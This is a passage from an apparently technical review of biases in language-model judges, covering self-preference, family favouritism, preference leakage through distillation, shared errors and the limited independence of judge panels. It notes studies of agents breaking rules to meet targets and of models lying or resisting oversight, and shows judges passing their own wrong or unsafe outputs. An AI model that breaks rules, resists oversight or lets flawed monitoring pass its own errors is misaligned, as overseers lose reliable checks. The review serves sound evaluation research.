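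Predictability might help explain why self-preference grew with model size in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled results. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a related measure, a model's uncertainty about the next word as it reads. Each of five models from different families was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any of the others'. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. At about 70 billion, it was equivalent to choosing among roughly 10% to 33% fewer equally likely words. A judge could use this lower uncertainty to recognise its own text, or it could favour any text it finds easy to predict, so the result fits both explanations.

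Pombal and colleagues found that predictability didn't fully explain self-preference on code. Among the outputs each judge found most predictable, nine judges together wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' failures. The margin of error was wide (1.10 to 2.61), and the ratio for medical conversations was only 1.03.

The same nine judges had a ratio of 1.88 for code they identified as their own and 0.72 for code they didn't. Recognition could explain this difference, but it could also arise if a judge that wrongly thinks a program is correct is more likely both to pass it and to claim it.

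### Making the same mistake twice

The third explanation needs neither recognition nor a preference for familiar wording. It needs only that a model finds some questions harder than others.

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong. If the risk were 20% on every question, two separate runs would both be wrong on 4% of questions. But suppose the risk is 80% on a fifth of the questions and 5% on the rest. The model still gets 20% wrong overall, but two runs are now both wrong on 13% of questions. In general, if *p* is the chance of an error on a given question,

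$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

Here E means the average over questions, and Var(*p*) measures how much the risk varies between them. In the example, the variance adds 9 points to the 4, making 13. If the first run is wrong, the second has a 65% chance of being wrong too (13 divided by 20). A judge that re-answers the question is in effect a second run, so it may well repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch.

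Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the question matters more than the author. They measured how uncertain judges were when choosing between a worse answer and a better one. Judges that were uncertain when the worse answer was their own also tended to be uncertain when it was another model's, with a correlation of .85.

But three large judges still showed some bias even when the other model had given the same wrong answer. Repeated reasoning could explain this too, because two models can choose the same wrong option for different reasons, and the judge may find only its own convincing.

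### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewording answers would remove the bias. Models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers looked at cases where the model acting as judge had answered wrongly and its opponent had answered correctly. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

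This small change made the judges more accurate. Mahbub and Feng tested four additional judges as a further check, and the share of correct verdicts rose by about 3 points for three of them and by 7 points for Mistral-Small. Human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The substitutions also affected judges more when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's.

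Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. But a synonym is a word the judge didn't choose, so it usually makes the text less predictable too, which could also explain the improvement.

An ability to identify its own answers probably doesn't explain why Mistral-Small favoured them. It correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time, but chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 73% of the cases where its verdict was consistent. The synonyms reduced the second figure to about 66% but barely changed the recognition rate.

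Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its opponent's answer. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen further if wording were the main cause. Judges also became better at identifying their own answers. The researchers concluded that, without differences in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. This supports the third explanation, but paraphrasing might also have weakened the opponent's argument.

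A further test suggests that style still matters. The researchers paired the opponent's correct option with reasons written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with reasons written by the opponent. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the reasons for it, but the two weaker judges didn't.

Part of the original bias may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in control to the same reading questions, the bias fell to 6.5 points in Llama 4 Scout. It fell below zero in the two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, meaning they supported other models' wrong answers slightly more than their own.

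Chen, Wang and colleagues had more success with rewriting. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), they report that rewriting both answers into one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Style may matter more in open-ended tasks, which often have no single right answer for the judge to agree or disagree with.

### Changing only the stated author

The most direct test of authorship bias is to keep the text the same and change the named author. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on summaries from one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labeled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect for the other collection or for Llama 2.

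Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference was close to zero (0.003 points). This figure adjusts for each judge's strictness and each model's skill at choosing, and excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores.

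Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the predictability explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But perplexity depends on wording, and none of the models had written the sentences. The result is better evidence against the repeated-reasoning explanation in matters of taste, because each model had distinctive preferences when choosing but didn't, on average, give its own choices higher marks.

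Judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labeled "another language model", regardless of their actual source. All ten judges showed this preference. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

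*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of stated authorship as very weak. When models rated the security risk of computer code, their average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whichever author the researchers named. The two studies may not disagree, since half a point is larger than the effect Chae and colleagues found for research proposals.

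Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same code when the user supplied it and when it appeared in the model's own earlier reply. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it was in their own replies. They also became worse at judging whether code worked. When the user supplied the code, a working program had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply.

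The effect was strongest when the model had written the code itself, and often disappeared when another model had written it. Neither predictability nor a repeated mistake obviously explains this, because the code and the question were the same in both positions. Some form of recognition explains it better, perhaps one that depends on both the code and its place in the conversation.

Developers can avoid these effects by hiding the author's name and asking for the verdict in a new conversation. But most studies that measured self-preference had already hidden the names, so labels can't explain the bias they found. Removing the name leaves the answer's wording and claims unchanged. Rewriting both answers in a neutral style may reduce a preference for familiar wording, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading still needs a verified answer for comparison or help from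 a model that doesn't make that mistake.

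## Judges that favour models from their own family

The simplest protection against self-preference is to use a different model as the judge. But the new judge may come from the same developer or have been trained on much of the same data. If judges also favour related models, replacing one Qwen model with another won't solve the problem.

Awuni and colleagues ran the clearest test of this, using four families of openly available models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered the same 194 requests. A judge from each family then compared all six pairs of answers to each request, once in each order, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

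An answer earned 1 point if the judge chose it in both orders, and half a point if the choice changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average of these points, so a judge with no preference between the families would give each 0.5.

### Separating family preference from quality

The obvious measure of family bias is the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others. On this measure, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased. It gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge looks fair, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501.

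But the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. Across the four families, the gap correlated at .95 with the family's estimated ability, so it mostly reflected which families wrote good answers.

Awuni and colleagues hold the target fixed and change the judge. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges. All four judges saw the same answers, so better answers from Qwen can't explain the 7.6-point difference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the support figures.

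| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Gap between judges | Own judge's support for other families | Gap between families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.486 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.486 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.501 | −0.004 |

The formula for the parts of a score shows why the two gaps differ. There, *b* was the target's apparent quality and γ was whatever one judge adds for one target. The judge's leniency drops out here, because every judge hands out the same total. The four values of *b* average zero, so a family that is *b* above average is 4*b*/3 above the other three. The same holds for γ, which gives

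$$\text{gap between families} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b + \gamma) \qquad\qquad \text{gap between judges} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma$$

Quality accounts for 8.4 of the 16 points in Qwen's gap between families. For Yi, it contributes −8.0 points, which hides a family preference of 7.6 points.

Both methods give an average of 6.7 points across the four families (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), because the quality differences cancel out. The correction changes only how much each family contributes to that average.

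The same problem affects one of the paper's robustness checks. When the researchers removed the Qwen judge, the overall figure fell to 3.7 points, which they take as a sign that the families don't contribute equally. But Qwen's answers stayed in the comparison, so the quality differences no longer cancelled out. The 3.7 is the average of the other three families' uncorrected gaps, while their corrected gaps average about 6.5.

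### What else could produce the 6.7 points

Swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' choice in 55.4% of cases. The Gemma judge's choice changed 78.8% of the time, more than the 50% expected from coin flips, which means that it often picked whichever answer came first. Each reversal gives both answers half a point, so inconsistency probably makes the overall preference look smaller than it is. Among the pairs where judges were consistent, the preference was 21.1 points, although Awuni and colleagues warn that these pairs aren't typical.

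Inconsistency can look like family preference, just as it can look like self-preference. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so a Yi judge that chose at random, giving every family about 0.5, would seem to favour Yi by about 8 points. The real Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and reversed itself 53.4% of the time, so Yi's 7.6 points are weak evidence of favouritism. Inconsistency could also explain about half of Gemma's gap, but it doesn't explain Llama's or Qwen's, because their own judges gave them scores further above 0.5 than the other judges did.

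Awuni and colleagues also had three language researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One researcher failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on only 266 pairs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds.

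This check is less reassuring than it sounds. The two people often disagreed, and since every judge compared the same answers, adjusting for the answers' quality could hardly have changed the difference between judges. A more informative test would be whether the human verdicts agree with a family's own judge or with the other three when those judges disagree. The Qwen judge, for example, might be detecting real merits in Qwen's answers that the others miss.

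Judges may also favour their own family's text because it is familiar. That text was much more predictable to them, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other families' text. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else, such as a shared standard for good answers, could make text both more predictable and more highly rated. Adding a variable to this kind of statistical model can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable isn't the cause.

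The researchers report that no judge scored its own output, but this is hard to reconcile with their replication. In the main run, the larger model from each family was the judge. In the replication, the smaller models judged the same answers and favoured their own family by 6.6 points. Unless other models wrote the answers, one of the two runs must have included judges scoring their own output.

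A preference of this size could matter in practice. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points. This comparison is only rough, because the two figures measure different things.

### Human scores as the standard

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in some families but not others. Their nine judges, from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families, scored their own and one another's answers to 596 prompts. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers modelled a judge's score as the sum of the judge's general leniency, a multiple of the average human score, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for answers from other models in its family. They also included an adjustment for each criterion.

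The Claude and GPT judges overrated models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet too high. The Llama and Mistral judges didn't show this bias. The researchers describe many of these effects as small, but the average scores were so close that small effects could change the ranking.

Unlike Awuni and colleagues' comparison, this method relies on the human scores to capture all differences in quality. Those scores were noisy, with an average reliability of .28, although all three people gave the same score 81% of the time because most scores were high. If Claude's answers were better in ways that the human scores only partly captured, Claude judges would seem to give their own family a bonus even if every competent judge rated those answers just as highly. Judges from weaker families would show no bonus, or a negative one. Spiliopoulou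 and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

Noisy human scores can inflate the estimates, but two of the researchers' checks make it less likely that noise explains the Claude and GPT bonuses. Both bonuses remained when the researchers removed the two weakest models' answers, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from model judges in a family outside the comparison. Adjusting for answer length made almost no difference.

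### Relatives by training

Models made by different companies can still be related. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, and the new model may pick up the existing model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers.

In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained three copies of a small Mistral model, one on each set of answers, and did the same with a Qwen model. The three teacher models judged these student models against each other on two public sets of questions.

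The researchers measured the bias by comparing the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it got from both teachers. Suppose two students are equally good, and each wins 60% of the time according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%. As in Awuni and colleagues' method, the target stays the same and the judge changes.

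For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%). Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread.

But both pairs with a large score include Gemini. The score measures only how much two judges disagree, so Gemini favouring its own student would be enough to explain all three results. GPT-4o and Llama might also have similar preferences. Each would then rate the other's student as highly as its own, and their score would be near zero even if both were biased.

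The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. These are the scores for the GPT and Gemini pair, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| The judge's relation to the writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and same series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
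| Same company, older series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

The second row shows that a preference can survive an extra generation, since GPT-4o favoured a model that had learned from its student almost as much as it favoured the student. The decline in the last two rows fits the idea that judges favour closer relatives more. But the judges in the last row were also older and probably weaker, and weaker judges' verdicts are closer to random, which would lower the score even if relatedness had no effect.

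The judges generally couldn't identify their own students, with accuracy around or below chance. But a small classifier trained by Li and colleagues could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for the Llama and Gemini pair.

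Models that judge image captions show similar patterns. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions, then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's average score. Four of the models, from different developers, were built on Qwen language models. In nine of the 12 possible pairings within this group, the judge gave the other model above-average support. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which reused some of its components or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no known family connection, also strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues say they can't determine the cause because the companies haven't disclosed enough about how they trained the models.

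Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to the target.

### Tests that found little or no family preference

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared how 24 models behaved in situations that tempt them to lie, manipulate users or resist oversight. Their main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models came first and second. To check for favouritism, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same transcripts.

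The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on a five-point scale, but the GPT and Gemini judges also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. The Claude judge's higher ratings alone therefore don't show that it favours its own family. After adjusting for how widely each judge spread its scores, Petrova and Burden put the remaining bias at 0.01 points, which they consider negligible.

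They don't give a margin of error for this figure, and it was probably large. If the transcripts were spread evenly over the 24 models, only about 56 came from Claude models. A rough calculation from the judges' reported spreads and correlations then gives a margin of about 0.25 points either way. A bias of that size wouldn't affect most of the ranking, which runs from 2.92 to 4.66. But it could change which model comes first, because the top Claude model was only 0.13 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

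Comparisons like this one also have to account for how generously each judge scores overall. The Claude judge's average was 4.06, compared with 3.43 for the GPT judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) defines bias as a judge's score for an answer from a model in its own family minus the average score from judges outside the family. A generous judge would get a positive result even if it treated every family alike. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the same difference calculated on answers from unrelated models.

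In *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini judge and a Claude judge compared ten models' answers with GPT-4o's and decided which answer showed more of a personality trait, such as politeness. Each model's score runs from −1 to 1. On average, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models 0.40 higher for politeness than the Claude judge did. But it also rated newer GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, 0.30 higher, so only 0.10 of the difference is specific to Gemini models.

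Averaged over 40 traits, this family effect was tiny, at 0.025 for Gemini models and 0.016 for Claude models. Effects on individual traits were often much larger, but they went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. The effect was statistically significant for 17 traits with Gemini models and 13 with Claude models. Its typical size, ignoring direction, was 0.11 for Gemini models and 0.07 for Claude models.

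Some of these differences don't look like favouritism. The largest, 0.54, was for giving conclusions without full reasoning, which is usually a fault. The Gemini judge saw more of this in Gemini models than the Claude judge did. About a third of the 0.54 came from the judges disagreeing about the GPT models used as a baseline. Findeis and colleagues say they can't tell whether a judge prefers its own family or understands a trait differently. Some traits would be easy to check without a judge. For example, the Claude judge saw relatively more bold and italic text in Claude models' answers, and a program could count it.

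A related test of self-preference also found very little effect. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, used four models to judge whether AI agents broke rules to meet performance targets. They normally left out a judge's verdicts on its own behaviour. Including them would have changed the outcome in only 6 of 318 cases and left the ranking the same. But each outcome was the median of several judges' scores, which one biased judge can rarely change. The small change is good evidence that the panel's verdicts were stable, but it doesn't show that the individual judges were unbiased.

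### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains part of the split. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the better answer to open-ended requests, which leaves plenty of room for taste, while Petrova and Burden's judges had a list of good and bad behaviours to look for in each scenario. In *Preference Leakage*, the bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. But specific criteria don't always remove the bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' judges followed the same written criteria as the human raters, and the Claude and GPT judges still favoured models from their own families.

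Newer models might also be less biased. Awuni and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, as did Spiliopoulou and colleagues, while Petrova and Burden used judges from late 2025. But Findeis and colleagues found family-specific differences on individual traits using judges from 2025 and targets as recent as Claude Opus 4.7. These studies also used different tasks and methods, so they can't show whether the models' age made the difference.

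Awuni and colleagues had enough judgments to distinguish 6.7 points from zero with confidence, but Petrova and Burden's comparison may have lacked the statistical power to detect a modest preference. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

Judges from different families may also share a preference, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it. Petrova and Burden argue that if the Claude judge were responding to Claude's style, the GPT and Gemini judges wouldn't have favoured Claude models by similar amounts. But all three judges may like cautious, carefully explained refusals, and Claude models may write more of them. The Claude judge's scores correlated well with people's on 50 transcripts (.84), but a small bonus for three of the 24 models would barely lower that correlation.

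Developers still rely on single judges for rankings that include models from the judge's own family. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to grade 25 models on questions about images and videos. The judge had a reference answer and a list of required points for each question, which should limit the influence of its own preferences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 53.6%, but this doesn't show that the judge was neutral, because Claude models might have scored lower with a different judge. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 44.6%, two points behind GPT-6.1 Sol, so even a small family preference could affect their order.

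## How shared mistakes limit a second model or a panel

A judge with no ties to the target can still miss the target's mistakes if it makes the same ones. The value of a second model therefore depends partly on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. For 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

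Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same one more often than random picking would predict without having anything special in common. But this makes little difference when one model checks another, because the judge accepts the wrong answer either way.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. According to the HELM coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their joint errors 13.5 points more often than two average models do, about six times the effect of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face the same calculation gives 5 points, slightly less than the developer effect. Faults in the answer key may explain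 some of the accuracy effect, because two models that are right where the key is wrong count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, which is what a judge does when it re-answers each question. The graded score counts every answer that matches the judge's, right or wrong, so

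$$\text{graded accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{target right, judge wrong})$$

A judge model scores another model too high when the two make the same errors, and too low when the other model correctly answers questions that the judge would get wrong. The judges scored weaker models too high and stronger models too low, and some gave especially inflated scores to weaker models from their own company. Shared errors alone can therefore look like a preference for models from the same family, even if those models' style doesn't raise their scores.

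### A measure of similarity

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader measure of how alike two models are. It covers all the questions, including those that only one model gets wrong, and uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that is 51% sure of an answer from one that is 99% sure.

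For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the results over all the options. This is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

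$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and *m* is the number of options. Suppose two models each average 80% on four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

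Goel and colleagues had 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam-style questions. Nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of .84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, since strong answering models tend to resemble strong judges. After the researchers adjusted for the answering models' accuracy, the correlations ranged from .35 to .65.

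For example, when Qwen2.5-72B acted as judge, it marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. When the same questions came with answer options, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Questions are usually harder without options, so the judge probably marked many wrong answers from both models correct.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge that grades by answering the question itself and comparing answers would produce the same result without any preference, because similar models more often give the same answers as the judge.

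The researchers also compared each of 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Similarity also seems to matter when one model trains another, since strong models gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes.

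### How often two models accept the same false claim

For a yes-or-no judgement, a short formula connects accuracy, error correlation and missed errors. Suppose two models each decide whether claims are true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of the false claims that the first and second models accept. If the models erred independently, the share accepted by both would be $p_1 p_2$.

The correlation *r* between two yes-or-no events is the amount by which they coincide beyond this, divided by the product of their standard deviations, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

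$$r = \frac{P(\text{both accept}) - p_1 p_2}{s_1 s_2}$$

An event with probability *p* has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the target and the second model each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 16.6% of false claims will be accepted by both (0.09 + 0.36 × 0.21). The table compares two ways to improve on this. Its last column gives the share of the target's errors that the second model catches by disagreeing.

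| Second model | Error rates | Correlation | Both accept | Target's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% and 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| Less correlated | 30% and 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| More accurate | 30% and 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% | 58% |

In this example, cutting the second model's error rate to 20% helps about twice as much as cutting the correlation to 0.26. A second model with a 30% error rate would need a correlation as low as 0.17 to do as well as the one with a 20% error rate.

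This comparison may overstate the benefit of a more accurate second model, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which might raise the correlation. But the correlation would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.58 to cancel the more accurate model's whole advantage.

### Pairing models from different families

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how much it helps to use a model from a different family. The study used five sets of claims and 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters.

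Their family comparison uses probes rather than the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a weight to each activation.

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
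|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families than within them. But in cross-family pairs, the share of false claims that both probes accepted was less than a percentage point lower with mass-mean probes and slightly higher with logistic probes. This is partly because two families had only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and could only appear in cross-family pairs. After the researchers removed them, the share with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair, while the share with mass-mean probes was still lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). Among models of similar size, that difference was no longer statistically significant, although few pairs remained.

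Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model would learn more by testing candidates on claims with known answers than by looking at who developed each model.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared probes with written answers, after adjusting the threshold so that both accepted the same share of claims. Pairs of written answers accepted 13.3% of false claims, and pairs of mass-mean probes accepted 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from greater accuracy. The part due to independent errors fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only the probes learned from labelled examples.

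In these tests the models judged fixed claims. Their errors may be more correlated when one model judges text the other has written. A critic from another family may do better if it works through a solution step by step than if it only accepts or rejects a claim.

### A check that needs no answer key

Measuring shared errors this way requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing this, by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, they give a model "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and, separately, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept the whole pair, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

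The check misses what Gorbett and colleagues call shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in six of those pairs, the check detects six shared errors. It misses the other four because both models reject the true claim, which makes their wrong answers consistent.

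No calculation on the verdicts alone can find those four, because the same verdicts would be correct if the truth were the other way round. The marks in the toy example of judges with a shared generosity had the same problem.

With ordinary written answers, the check found between 71% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, largely because the models said yes too often and so contradicted themselves often. With that tendency removed, it found 30% to 78%. For probes on three of the datasets, it found 5% to 39%. The check works worst on consistent models, because a model that learns to answer opposite claims consistently will contradict itself less even if it is wrong just as often. It also requires every pair to contain exactly one true claim, which is harder to guarantee outside a prepared dataset.

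Another approach is to look for signs of error in the activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. With mass-mean probes, it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 64% on new ones (guessing gives 50%). The classifier worked as well with activations from one model as with activations from both. On familiar data, probes trained to recognise true claims did better, at 90%.

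### Why nine judges can be worth two

Adding more judges reduces random error, but less and less as their errors become more correlated. If each judge's error has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the average of *k* judges has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance *v/n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do the same job, or the *effective votes*:

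$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With no correlation, nine judges count as nine independent votes. With a correlation of 0.391, five judges count as 1.95 votes, nine count as 2.18, and an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.391, or 2.56.

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two responses.

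| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was 0.2 points better than the best judge on MNLI, well within the margin of error, and worse on the other three datasets. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it seems, since 29 of the 319 answers that all the judges agreed on were wrong.

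With written verdicts too, the correlation between judges from the same model family was only 0.047 higher than between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, came from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth.

Changing the wording of the instructions barely affected the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried giving more weight to better judges and estimating each judge's typical errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges with independent errors. A less stable method that used the correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench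 but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the idea to 32 judges on the same three datasets of sentences and explanations. Their panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were worth. By the formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.43 to 0.49 between judges.

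Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations above 0.94 between repeated votes from small Qwen3 models on LLMBar, a test of AI judges. One of these models was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

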